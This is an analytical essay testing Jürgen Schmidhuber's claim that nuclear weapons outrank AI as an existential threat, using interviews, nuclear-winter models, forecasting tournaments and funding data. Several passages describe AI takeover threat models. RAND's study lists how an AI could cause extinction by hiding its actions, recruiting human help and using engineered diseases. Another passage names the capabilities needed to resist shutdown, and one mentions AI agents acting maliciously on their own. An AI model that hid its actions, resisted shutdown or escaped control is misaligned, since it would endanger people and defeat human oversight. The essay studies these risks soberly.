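# Schmidhuber's claim that nuclear weapons, not AI, are the main existential threat

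## What Schmidhuber said about hydrogen bombs and AI

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, has said in a series of interviews beginning in 2023 that hydrogen bombs worry him far more than AI does. A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear weapon, uses nuclear fusion and is usually many times more powerful than the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. Schmidhuber is a pioneer of neural networks, the layered learning programs behind present-day AI. He and his student Sepp Hochreiter invented long short-term memory (LSTM), a neural network with a built-in memory for sequences, which technology companies later used for speech recognition and translation. He heads the AI programme at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia and is a scientific director of the AI laboratory IDSIA in Switzerland.

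Schmidhuber makes the comparison in a sentence or two, usually when answering a question about something else, and it can be read as several different claims. Some are close to undeniable, while others depend on what AI will become, a subject on which he holds unusual views.

### The interviews

In March 2023, thousands of people, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause work on their most powerful systems for six months. At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, announced that he had left Google to speak about the dangers of AI. Daniel (2023) reported in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat* that Hinton thought AI was a bigger threat than climate change. Like Schmidhuber, Hinton had little faith in a pause, which he called "utterly unrealistic", but he thought the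 existential risk was close enough to need hard work right away.

Schmidhuber took the other side within days, in an interview with the Guardian. Fox News' *Does artificial intelligence pose threat to humanity?* quotes the main passages. He said that bad actors can use the same tools that improve people's lives, but that others can use those tools against them. He added that the long-standing threat from nuclear bombs troubled him far more than "the new little dangers of AI that we see now."

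Later that month, Hessie Jones asked him in an interview for Forbes how much control humans have over the technology. Schmidhuber replied that, from sticks and rocks to gunpowder, rockets and drones, people who used a new technology for their own ends soon found their opponents using it against them. He expected the pattern to continue, but did not see the AI arms race as "remotely as existential a threat as the good old nuclear warheads".

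Jones had asked about control over AI, but Schmidhuber replied by talking about what people do to each other with it. The history he told is also not very reassuring, because it includes nuclear warheads. Both superpowers acquired them, and Schmidhuber still regards the result as the worst danger around. If hydrogen bombs did not become safe when both sides had them, then both sides having AI weapons can't by itself show that those will be safe. He would need a further reason to think that defence keeps up with attack for AI when it did not for missiles.

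On 15 June 2023 Schmidhuber recorded a long conversation with the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. The full show notes, on Voicerank, include several direct quotations. He said that some of the people who wrote the warning letters "are just seeking attention". His own worry was "60 year old technology that can wipe out civilization within two hours", with no AI involved. (The first hydrogen bomb test took place in 1952, and long-range missiles with such warheads entered service around 1960, so "60 year old" fits the missiles better than the bomb itself.) But he granted that "there is no proof that we will be safe forever", and the notes describe him as a supporter of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers or users intend. The shortened notes in Chartable's *Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber* break off right after the "two hours" remark, so they omit his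 concession about safety.

Schmidhuber made this claim most fully in July 2024, when the Chinese outlet Jazzyear asked him at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai whether AI could pose threats comparable to nuclear weapons (田, 2024, *Jürgen Schmidhuber*). He said that people can make weapons out of AI, as cheap AI-driven drones had shown in recent wars, "but currently, AI does not pose new existential threats." He said people should be much more afraid of hydrogen bombs on rockets, which can destroy a big city within seconds, and added that he had been saying this for decades.

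Another podcast episode with Schmidhuber appeared on 16 January 2025. Metacast's *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025) lists "AI vs. hydrogen bombs" as a topic in a chapter on existential risk. It also describes the episode as the unreleased second part of an earlier interview, so the episode is poor evidence of what he thought in 2025. In July 2026 he spoke for an hour on the Big Technology Podcast and did not mention hydrogen bombs, but his remarks on AI's limits are relevant to the comparison. According to the transcript in StationLM's *AI Pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2026), he said that "the only AI that is working well is the AI behind your screen" and argued that no machine in the physical world can yet do what a plumber or a little boy can do.

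### Cities, civilisation and the species

Schmidhuber uses the word "existential" loosely, and his ranking of nuclear weapons above AI can change with the definition. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Extinction means the death of all humans, though some forecasting studies also count an event that leaves a few thousand alive. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity, but not necessarily everyone. Researchers often set the threshold at a tenth of the world's people dying within five years.

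A tenth of the world's people is now about 800 million. The scenario he described to Jazzyear, one hydrogen bomb on one big city, could kill millions, far fewer than that. The podcast version, with civilisation gone in two hours, describes a full exchange between large arsenals. That would very probably be a global catastrophe, but it would be an existential one only if the survivors died out or never rebuilt anything like what they had lost.

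A person's view of the risk of extinction can differ sharply from their view of the risk of global catastrophe. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier denies that AI poses a risk of human extinction, but in the next sentence he ranks it with pandemics and nuclear war as "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". Someone else could believe that nuclear war is more likely to kill a billion people, but that a hostile superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) is more likely to kill everyone, because nobody would be hunting the survivors of a war. That person would agree with Schmidhuber about global catastrophe and disagree with him about extinction.

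### Four claims

Even with the measure fixed, a listener could take any of the following from his remarks:

- Hydrogen bombs are a greater danger than AI today.
- Hydrogen bombs will be a greater danger than AI over this century as a whole.
- Hydrogen bombs deserve more attention than AI does.
- People can set the risk from AI aside.

Schmidhuber's qualifiers support only a claim about the present. He told the Guardian about the dangers "that we see now" and Jazzyear about what AI does "currently". He used no such word in the Forbes interview, but he was talking about an arms race already under way. In none of these remarks did he predict that nuclear weapons will remain the greater threat. The show notes of June 2023 contrast nuclear weapons with "speculative risks from advanced AI", which would extend the comparison to future systems, but that phrase is the note-writer's summary, and in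 the words quoted from Schmidhuber himself he names only the bombs.

Schmidhuber comes closer to taking a position on where people should direct their attention. He tells them to be much more afraid of hydrogen bombs than of AI, and his jibe about attention-seeking letter writers also suggests that they should worry less about AI. But he has not said in these interviews how anyone should divide money or research time between the two.

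The evidence is mixed on whether Schmidhuber dismisses AI risk. His phrase "little dangers" describes the risks as small in absolute terms, and someone who hears only that phrase will reasonably conclude that there is not much to worry about. But he was referring to the dangers visible in 2023, and a month later he conceded that nobody can prove lasting safety. It would be unfair to attribute the dismissive view to him, although that is the view readers can most easily use the quotation to support.

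### The argument in premises

Written out, the reasoning behind the remarks is short.

1. Arsenals of hydrogen bombs exist, and their owners could destroy civilisation with them within hours.
2. No AI system that exists today could do the same.
3. Of two things, the greater threat at a given time is the one that could do more damage at that time.
4. So hydrogen bombs are a greater threat today than AI.

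Schmidhuber states the first two premises but not the third. The third is false on its own, because a threat depends on likelihood as well as damage. An asteroid ten kilometres wide could do more harm than any arsenal, but few people would call it the greater threat this year. This flaw matters little here, because if present AI has no chance of ending civilisation, any chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war makes the bombs the greater threat. The argument is in doubt only if the second premise has exceptions, for instance if AI in the hands of a government or a terrorist group makes some other disaster more likely. By saying "without any AI", Schmidhuber treats the two dangers as separate, though they may be connected.

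Schmidhuber said "currently" in July 2024, so the second premise also describes only the AI systems of that time and has to be checked again for each new generation. He has been saying the same thing for decades, but this adds less support than it seems to, because a statement that AI is harmless at present can be true every year for forty years without indicating when it will stop being true.

For this reason, the argument largely fails to answer the people it was aimed at. Hinton said that the danger was near enough to prepare for, not that the chatbots of 2023 could destroy civilisation. In 1938, someone using Schmidhuber's reasoning would have correctly ranked poison gas as a greater threat than the atomic bomb, which did not yet exist, but that ranking would not have helped them foresee the atomic bombings of 1945.

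The greatest threat today may not be the greatest threat over the century, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war is 0.1 per cent every year, which gives a chance of about 7 per cent over 75 years. Suppose also that the chance of an equal disaster from AI is zero for the first ten years and 0.5 per cent in each of the next 65, which gives about 28 per cent over the same period. Schmidhuber's comparison would then be correct for the first ten years, but over the full 75 years AI would be about four times as likely as nuclear war to cause such a disaster.

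To extend his ranking from today to the whole century, Schmidhuber has to assume that future AI will leave people unharmed. He cannot argue that AI will stay too weak to threaten civilisation, because he believes the opposite. He told Jazzyear that AI will soon be much smarter than humans, and that self-driven AIs will spread through the solar system and then the galaxy in a way that humans cannot follow. In the 2026 podcast he said that such beings, rather than anyone resembling today's humans, will make almost all the important decisions. He does believe that they will leave people unharmed, for reasons unrelated to bombs, and the strength of his long-run ranking depends on those reasons.

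The claim about attention also requires that extra time or money do more good when spent on nuclear weapons than on AI. That depends on how large each danger is, how much can still be done about it, and how many people are already working on it. Extra effort can do more good on a smaller problem that almost nobody has worked on. Timing also matters, because if researchers must make advanced AI safe before anyone builds it, they have to do that work while AI is still the lesser danger.

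Ranking nuclear weapons above AI as a threat does not show that people can set AI risk aside. Heart disease kills more people than cancer, but hospitals still treat cancer. To dismiss a risk, one has to show that it is small in itself or that nothing can be done about it, and the danger of hydrogen bombs is not evidence of either.

### LeCun's version

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, also ranked AI low among existential risks. At the end of May 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he wrote that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list, largely because it did not exist yet. He and Schmidhuber have quarrelled for years over who deserves credit for deep learning, so loyalty to a shared camp does not explain their agreement.

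LeCun and Schmidhuber give different reasons when they discuss the future. LeCun's first reason is that nobody had a design for a machine with even animal-level intelligence, so planning for its safety was premature. His second is that intelligence does not bring a wish to survive or dominate, so a superintelligent machine would have no built-in desire for self-preservation and engineers could choose its aims. Schmidhuber partly agrees with the first reason, since he too says that a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, will not by itself amount to general intelligence. He disagrees with the second because he expects machines that set their own goals and then outgrow their makers.

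The two rankings are therefore vulnerable to different evidence. Rapid progress in AI counts against LeCun's claim that the problem is premature, but not against Schmidhuber's view, because he has predicted such progress since the 1970s. Evidence that capable systems pursue aims their makers did not intend would be a problem for both men, especially Schmidhuber, who does not expect people to remain in charge.

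## How likely each danger is to end humanity

Schmidhuber bases his argument on the factual claims that the owners of hydrogen bombs could destroy civilisation within hours and that no existing AI system could do the same. The claim about bombs holds up well if it means that a war could kill a large share of humanity, but badly if it means that a war could kill everyone. In the best-known forecasts that cover both dangers, AI is the likelier cause of extinction this century.

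### From burning cities to famine

Nine states owned about 12,187 nuclear weapons at the start of 2026, according to *World nuclear forces*, a yearly count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The United States and Russia held almost 86 per cent of them. Armed forces had deployed about 4,012 of the weapons and kept 2,100 to 2,200 of those on ballistic missiles at high alert. The world total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old warheads, and SIPRI expects new warheads to outnumber dismantled ones soon.

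Those missiles could reach their targets well within Schmidhuber's two hours, but most of the deaths would come much later. A nuclear explosion over a city starts fires across a wide area. The fires can merge into a firestorm, whose heat drives smoke upwards. Soot that reaches the stratosphere is above the rain that would otherwise wash it out, so it can stay there for years, spread around the world and block sunlight. This causes a nuclear winter, in which temperatures drop and crops fail even in countries that no bomb hit.

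In 2022 a team of climate, crop and fishery modellers studied six hypothetical nuclear wars, each lasting a week. Five were between India and Pakistan, and the sixth and largest pitted the United States and its allies against Russia. The team used a climate model to simulate how the soot from each war would change the weather, and crop and fishery models to simulate how that weather would affect food production. They then calculated how many people the remaining food could keep alive.

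| Weapons used on cities | Yield of each (kilotons) | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 | 15 | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 250 | 50 | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 250 | 100 | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 500 | 100 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 | 100 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

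The figures are based on a 2010 population of about 6.7 billion in the countries covered, and on the assumptions that countries stop trading food and that people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock.

In this model, 250 bombs with the yield of the Hiroshima bomb (about 15 kilotons), none of them hydrogen bombs, would starve about 14 per cent of humanity, which is enough for a global catastrophe. In the largest war modelled, the explosions kill about one person in twenty, and hunger threatens nearly fifteen times as many.

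How many people starve also depends on what the survivors do. If they ate all the crops now fed to animals, wasted no food at home and shared food evenly across the world, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot in the air. The modellers did not expect such sharing to be easy. With 150 million tonnes, crop production would fall by about 90 per cent within four years, and sharing could not make up for the loss.

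The worst case also requires 4,400 warheads, more than all nine nuclear states had deployed at the start of 2026, so the two sides would have to bring weapons out of storage. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, uses 2,000 warheads for its largest scenario. It notes that a country at war would more likely use about half its arsenal than all of it.

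### How much soot would rise

Scientists agree that a large amount of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about how much a nuclear war would put there. According to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, researchers at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling, while researchers at Livermore and Los Alamos, the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, generally do not. Ross thinks institutional interests have a lot to do with this. If the smoke from an enemy's cities would starve the attacker's own population, a first strike makes little sense, and the weapons laboratories belong to a system that plans for one. That may explain why their scientists looked for weaknesses in the theory, but it doesn't show whether the weaknesses are real.

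Smoke from the Canadian wildfires of 2017 and the Australian wildfires of 2019 and 2020 rose high into the stratosphere after sunlight heated it, as the models predict. But it contained at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot, 250 times less than the smallest war in the table would produce. So the fires confirm that smoke can rise this way, but they don't show how much smoke a burning city would send up.

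The National Academies committee found the largest uncertainties in the fires and in how people would behave afterwards. Researchers have poor data on how much of a modern city would burn, how rubble burns compared with standing buildings, and how much of the rising soot would be removed by rain. Each step from explosion to famine adds more uncertainty. The committee did no modelling of its own, left out radioactive fallout and did not side with either camp.

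Schmidhuber's claim doesn't depend on the worst case. In the model, 16 million tonnes of soot, about a ninth of the largest figure, would starve more than a tenth of humanity. But if hardly any soot reached the stratosphere, the 360 million direct deaths would be less than a tenth, and reaching a tenth would take more deaths from fallout, disease and the breakdown of trade and medicine. Those further deaths are plausible after a war on this scale, though nobody has good estimates of them.

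### Whether anyone would survive

Even in the scenario in the bottom row of the table, about a billion people survive. Australia does better than almost anywhere else in the model because it depends heavily on wheat, which grows fairly well there in the cooler weather. New Zealand also suffers relatively little. The modellers expected both countries to receive refugees from Asia and elsewhere.

RAND, the American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, examined whether AI could wipe out humanity in its 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They started from the hypothesis that it could not, and tried to disprove this by working out how an AI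 might use nuclear weapons, diseases or climate change.

Vermeer's team concluded that some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads. People are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland. Any likely war would be much less destructive than this scenario, because governments would fire fewer weapons and aim them at each other instead of trying to kill everyone.

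The team could not rule out the other routes. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but a combination of engineered diseases could come close to killing everyone, provided that the AI also reached the communities that had isolated themselves. A few hundred million tonnes of certain greenhouse gases, far more potent than carbon dioxide, could make the whole planet too hot to live on. To carry out any such plan, an AI would need four things:

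- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the necessary physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to get human help and hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going once there were no people to maintain it

Vermeer considers this immensely difficult but possible. RAND's analysis of extinction risk therefore weighs against Schmidhuber's ranking, although it compares existing bombs with a hypothetical AI.

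RAND may also have made human extinction look harder for AI to cause than it is. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that the study neglects loss of control, in which AI systems gain the power governments now hold. An AI in that position could take as long as it liked and could order some people to kill others, as governments have done in past genocides. The objection is fair, but it assumes the AI has already gained control, which is probably the hardest part. By studying only extinction, RAND also set aside two other existential catastrophes, a permanent loss of control in which nobody died and a nuclear war from which the surviving billion never recovered.

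### Forecasts that cover both dangers

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human aims. He counts any destruction of humanity's long-term potential as an existential catastrophe, so his figure for nuclear war includes a collapse with no recovery. Both figures are careful estimates, but they are one person's judgement.

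Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, compares Ord's figures with those from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. The tournament had 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and 80 experts on the various dangers. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed and revised them in teams. The institute offered prizes for written arguments that helped others forecast better. Because forecasts for 2100 could not be checked in time to award prizes, it scored the long-range questions by how well participants predicted each other's answers.

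The superforecasters gave these median answers. Catastrophe again means the death of more than a tenth of humanity, and extinction includes any outcome that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| AI catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| AI extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

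The superforecasters agreed with Schmidhuber that nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, whichever date the forecast ran to. On extinction, they agreed with him only in their forecasts to 2030, which made nuclear weapons ten times as likely a cause as AI. In their forecasts to 2100, they thought AI was five times as likely a cause as nuclear weapons.

The two rankings differ because the superforecasters expected a nuclear catastrophe to leave survivors. Dividing their median probability of extinction by their median probability of catastrophe suggests, roughly, that fewer than one in fifty nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with more than one in six AI catastrophes. Some participants argued that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill people in remote places. Others answered that it might use up resources that everyone needs,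 or make the Earth uninhabitable for reasons of its own.

The AI experts gave much higher figures for AI, 12 per cent for catastrophe and 3 per cent for extinction by 2100. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A reader's comment under that announcement gives the experts' figure for nuclear extinction as 0.55 per cent. If that is right, the experts thought extinction from either cause was seven or eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, but both groups thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause it. Someone who thinks the experts' figures are too high can therefore still agree with them that AI is the more likely cause.

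Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument hardly changed anyone's mind. Later results have not settled who was right. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. But both groups had underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

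The superforecasters' low figure for AI extinction partly reflected doubt that very advanced AI would arrive. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the tournament, the institute asked them to suppose that AI able to replace human labour cheaply had arrived by 2070. Their median estimate for extinction by 2100 then rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent. Anyone convinced by recent progress that such AI is coming has reason to give more weight to the higher figure. But the superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers put AI extinction by 2100 at only 0.088 per cent, which is a reason to go lower. Their figure is close to the whole group's figure for nuclear extinction, although the best predictors tended to give lower estimates for every danger.

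### Estimates from 2026

David Gross, who won the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics, puts the chance of nuclear war at about 2 per cent a year. In the Scientific American article *Nuclear war may keep humanity from finding a ‘theory of everything’*, he starts from 1 per cent, which he attributes to experts of the last century, and doubles it because arms control treaties have collapsed, more countries have or want nuclear weapons, and nuclear-armed Russia is fighting a major war in Europe. In July 2026 he told the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings that this gives civilisation a half-life of 34 years.

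The arithmetic is correct, but it counts every nuclear war as the end of civilisation. A risk of 2 per cent a year gives a 78 per cent chance of nuclear war over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100. The superforecasters gave only a 4 per cent chance of a nuclear catastrophe, one that kills at least a tenth of humanity, over almost the same period. Both estimates could be right only if about nineteen in twenty nuclear wars killed fewer people than that. More likely, Gross thinks nuclear war is far more probable than they did.

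In an early 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, Daniel Holz, the physicist who chairs the board that sets the Doomsday Clock, estimated that the chance of civilisation ending within about a century, from all dangers combined, was most likely 30 to 50 per cent. He said he would be shocked if it were below 20 per cent. He called nuclear war the easiest route to that end to imagine, but declined to divide the total between causes because each danger can set off another.

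Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collected estimates for AI alone in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has given 10 to 25 per cent for a catastrophic outcome and Hinton 10 to 20 per cent, while the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99 per cent. LeCun thinks AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Some of them mean extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation or loss of control, so their figures are not directly comparable with Gross's. The 2022 tournament is still more useful than any of these for comparing the dangers on one scale.

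### How the ranking changes with the time horizon

The superforecasters put nuclear extinction ahead until 2030 and AI extinction ahead by 2050. The earlier example, about the end of civilisation, showed how such a reversal can happen, and for extinction it takes even smaller risks. Suppose that nuclear war has a 0.01 per cent chance of causing extinction every year, about ten times what the superforecasters thought. Suppose that AI has no chance of doing so for nine years, and then a 0.1 per cent chance every year. Over 74 years:

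- nuclear extinction: 1 − 0.9999⁷⁴ ≈ 0.7 per cent
- AI extinction: 1 − 0.999⁶⁵ ≈ 6 per cent

Nuclear weapons are the greater danger for the first nine years. The accumulated risk from AI catches up by the end of the tenth year, and by 2100 it is more than eight times as large as the nuclear risk.

A far smaller AI risk than this would also reverse the ranking. With the same nine safe years, an annual risk of just under 0.012 per cent would be enough to make AI more likely than nuclear weapons to end humanity by 2100.

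### "Currently" in late 2026

Schmidhuber said in July 2024 that AI "currently" posed no new existential threat, and few specialists would have disagreed. The 2026 International AI Safety Report still supported that claim. According to Axios, it found that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

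The same article mentions recent AI agents that acted maliciously on their own, much like the rogue systems some researchers fear. Such behaviour shows that an AI may act against people's wishes, but not that it could evade oversight for long or resist a determined attempt to shut it down.

Axios reported that Anthropic researchers also publicly acknowledged in September a chance that AI would kill off humanity within the next decade. One of them, Jacob Coxon, wrote that "No other human activity poses this level of danger." His view contradicts Schmidhuber's ranking, but a forecast for the next ten years is compatible with Schmidhuber's claim that today's systems cannot end humanity.

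None of this shows that any existing AI could cause as much destruction as an arsenal of hydrogen bombs, so Schmidhuber is probably still right that nuclear weapons are currently the main existential threat. That may change soon. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Axios that models are developing faster than people can anticipate.

### Guesses and near misses

A sceptic can object that the AI figures are guesswork, and Hinton says so of his own: "Anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess." Nuclear weapons, by contrast, have a history of near misses. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning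 system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

Rival states have had nuclear weapons since 1949 without fighting a nuclear war. If the risk of war had been 10 per cent a year, the chance of getting through those 77 years without one would have been about 1 in 3,300. At Gross's figure of 2 per cent a year it would have been 21 per cent, and at 1 per cent a year 46 per cent. The record is therefore strong evidence against very high estimates, but it isn't enough to choose between Gross's figure and half of it. There is no comparable record for AI, and the sceptic is right that estimates of the risk of nuclear war have a better basis.

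The advantage disappears when the question is extinction. Near misses are evidence of how easily a nuclear war could start, but not of how many people would survive it, and no two nuclear powers have ever fought one. Holz made the general point to Shapira that humanity has only one history and has not yet wiped itself out, so there are no past cases to count. Estimates of the risk of nuclear extinction depend on disputed soot models and guesses about the survivors. If the AI figures are worthless, they cannot support the claim that AI is the smaller danger, because the true risk could be higher or lower than those figures.

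The way researchers ask the question can also change the answer. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds gave extinction estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages, according to a comment under the institute's announcement. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but thought it was probably weaker among the tournament's participants. The effect is a good reason to distrust a figure such as 0.38 per cent taken alone, but a weaker reason to distrust the ranking, since the same superforecasters answered both extinction questions in percentages.

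## Competing for attention, and how AI changes nuclear risk

Even if hydrogen bombs are the greater threat today, extra money or work may do more good on AI, depending partly on how much each problem already receives.

### What the next ten million dollars buys

Neglectedness is how little money and effort a problem receives relative to its size. It matters because the first people to work on a problem usually take the most useful jobs, so each later recruit adds less. People often simplify this by assuming that every doubling of spending removes the same share of the harm.

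Suppose a large problem could cause 100 units of harm and already receives $1 billion a year. A smaller problem could cause 20 units and receives $20 million a year. Each doubling of spending on a problem removes 1 per cent of its harm. A donor has $10 million to give.

- Spent on the large problem, the gift raises the budget by 1 per cent, about 0.014 of a doubling, and prevents about 0.014 units of harm.
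- Spent on the small problem, it raises the budget by half, about 0.58 of a doubling, and prevents about 0.12 units.

The gift does about eight times as much good on the problem that is one-fifth the size. But this holds only if the two problems are equally easy to make progress on. If nobody knew how to make advanced AI safer, the small number of people trying would be no reason to fund more.

### Who pays for what

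Private donors have been leaving the nuclear field. The MacArthur Foundation, an American charity that had supported the field for more than 40 years, announced in 2021 that it would stop. By its own estimate, it supplied about 45 per cent of the philanthropic money for independent groups working on nuclear issues. It made over $30 million in final grants for 2020 to 2023, according to its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone’s Final Grantees*. After accounting for money from new donors, Toma (2022) expected the withdrawal to leave a gap of about $5 million a year after 2023 (*The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*).

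The decline began before MacArthur's announcement. Yearly totals from a database of peace and security grants, given in the forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, fell from $83.7 million in 2018 to $33.5 million in 2020 and $27.2 million in 2021. These figures are second-hand, and a few large grants can distort any one year. But they are in line with the estimate of Founders Pledge, which advises donors, that funding was about $47 million a year between 2014 and 2020.

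AI safety has done better with donors. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million in a single call for technical research, more than the whole nuclear total for 2021. The figures support Schmidhuber on this point, since private donors probably neglect nuclear war more than AI risk.

Governments, by contrast, appear to spend more on reducing nuclear risk than on AI safety. The careers charity 80,000 Hours has guessed that the world spends between $1 billion and $10 billion a year on reducing nuclear risk, nearly all of it public money. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the larger government efforts on AI safety, began in 2023 with £100 million. The researcher Stephen McAleese counted about 1,100 people working full-time on AI safety in 2025, many of them at AI companies. The International Atomic Energy Agency alone employs about 2,500,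 though many of them work on power, medicine or farming. AI safety has probably grown since these estimates, but it was much smaller than the nuclear field when they were made.

Which comparison matters depends on whether private and public money are interchangeable, and they probably are not. Governments seldom pay people to criticise their own war plans, and unofficial talks between experts from rival states can continue when diplomats have stopped meeting. A donor who pays for that kind of work has a good case for choosing nuclear risk, whatever the size of the government budget. If private and public money were interchangeable, losing every nuclear donor would cut total spending by about 1 per cent and hardly change the value of the next dollar.

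### Two priorities at once

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that lowering the chance of AI causing human extinction should be "a global priority", along with tackling other large-scale dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei signed it. The statement did not rank the risks, so its signatories could have agreed with Schmidhuber that nuclear weapons are a greater threat than AI.

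Nobel laureates and other experts took the same position at a meeting at the Vatican in July 2026. Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI assisted nuclear arms race* (2026) quotes from their declaration: "We must disarm the next arms race, both AI and nuclear."

A statement that allocates no money can call both AI and nuclear risk priorities without choosing between them. Still, the two compete less than Schmidhuber's comparison suggests, because few machine-learning engineers working on AI risk would otherwise have negotiated missile limits. National leaders' time may be the scarcest resource. When the presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they had 80 minutes for nuclear weapons, Ukraine, the Middle East, Korea and several other subjects.

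### Early warning and launch advice

Schmidhuber's missiles need no AI to wipe out civilisation, but AI may affect whether anyone fires them.

A president warned of incoming missiles may have only minutes to decide whether to fire back before they land. Satellites and radar supply the warning, and officers judge whether it is real. AI can combine data from many sensors faster than people can. In March 2026 the head of US nuclear forces told Congress that AI was "now integral" to his command's mission, according to *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026). Daryl Kimball runs the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for disarmament. He worries that software could go further and give a leader a list of targets to choose from.

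People under stress tend to trust a computer's advice over their own judgement (automation bias). In 1983 Stanislav Petrov correctly dismissed his computer's missile warning as false. An officer whose system had been correct for twenty years would find it harder to doubt its warning.

Even a good warning system will mostly raise false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a system gives one false alarm every ten years, and the chance of a surprise attack is 1 in 1,000 each year. False alarms then outnumber real ones by 100 to 1. If AI cut false alarms to one a century, they would still outnumber real ones by 10 to 1. This improvement would lower the risk of a mistaken launch unless the system's users became at least ten times as likely to act on a false alarm.

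### Finding hidden weapons

Nuclear states deter each other largely through second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. To protect it, they hide some missiles in submarines and move others on trucks. AI that analyzes satellite images, sonar recordings and other signals could make the submarines and trucks easier to find.

A modest improvement in tracking can greatly increase the chance of destroying all of a state's hidden launchers. Suppose a state has ten and its enemy has the same independent chance of destroying each one. If that chance is 50 per cent, the enemy destroys all ten about once in a thousand attempts. If it is 90 per cent, the enemy destroys all ten about 35 per cent of the time, and if it is 99 per cent, about 90 per cent of the time.

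A government would have to be reckless to start a nuclear war with a 65 per cent chance of retaliation. But the state that owns the launchers cannot be sure how well its enemy can track them, so it may build more weapons, or plan to fire at the first warning of an attack, before its weapons can be destroyed. Kimball fears an arms race and a greater temptation to strike first in a crisis.

It is hard to say how far this has gone, because states keep their tracking methods secret and the side being tracked can use AI too, for example to design better decoys. The risk also depends on policy. American planners have long required the ability to destroy as many of an enemy's nuclear weapons as possible, which they call damage limitation. A Pentagon official leading a strategy review wants to give that aim less weight, according to the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed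 by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026). The official also wants more "credible" options for using smaller nuclear weapons in a regional war, which could make a first use more likely.

### Attacks on command systems

Nuclear command systems carry warnings to leaders and orders to the forces. An attacker who broke into one could fake a warning or block an order, and AI could help the attacker find weak points. Adding AI to a command system also creates new weak points, because an attacker might corrupt the data the software learns from.

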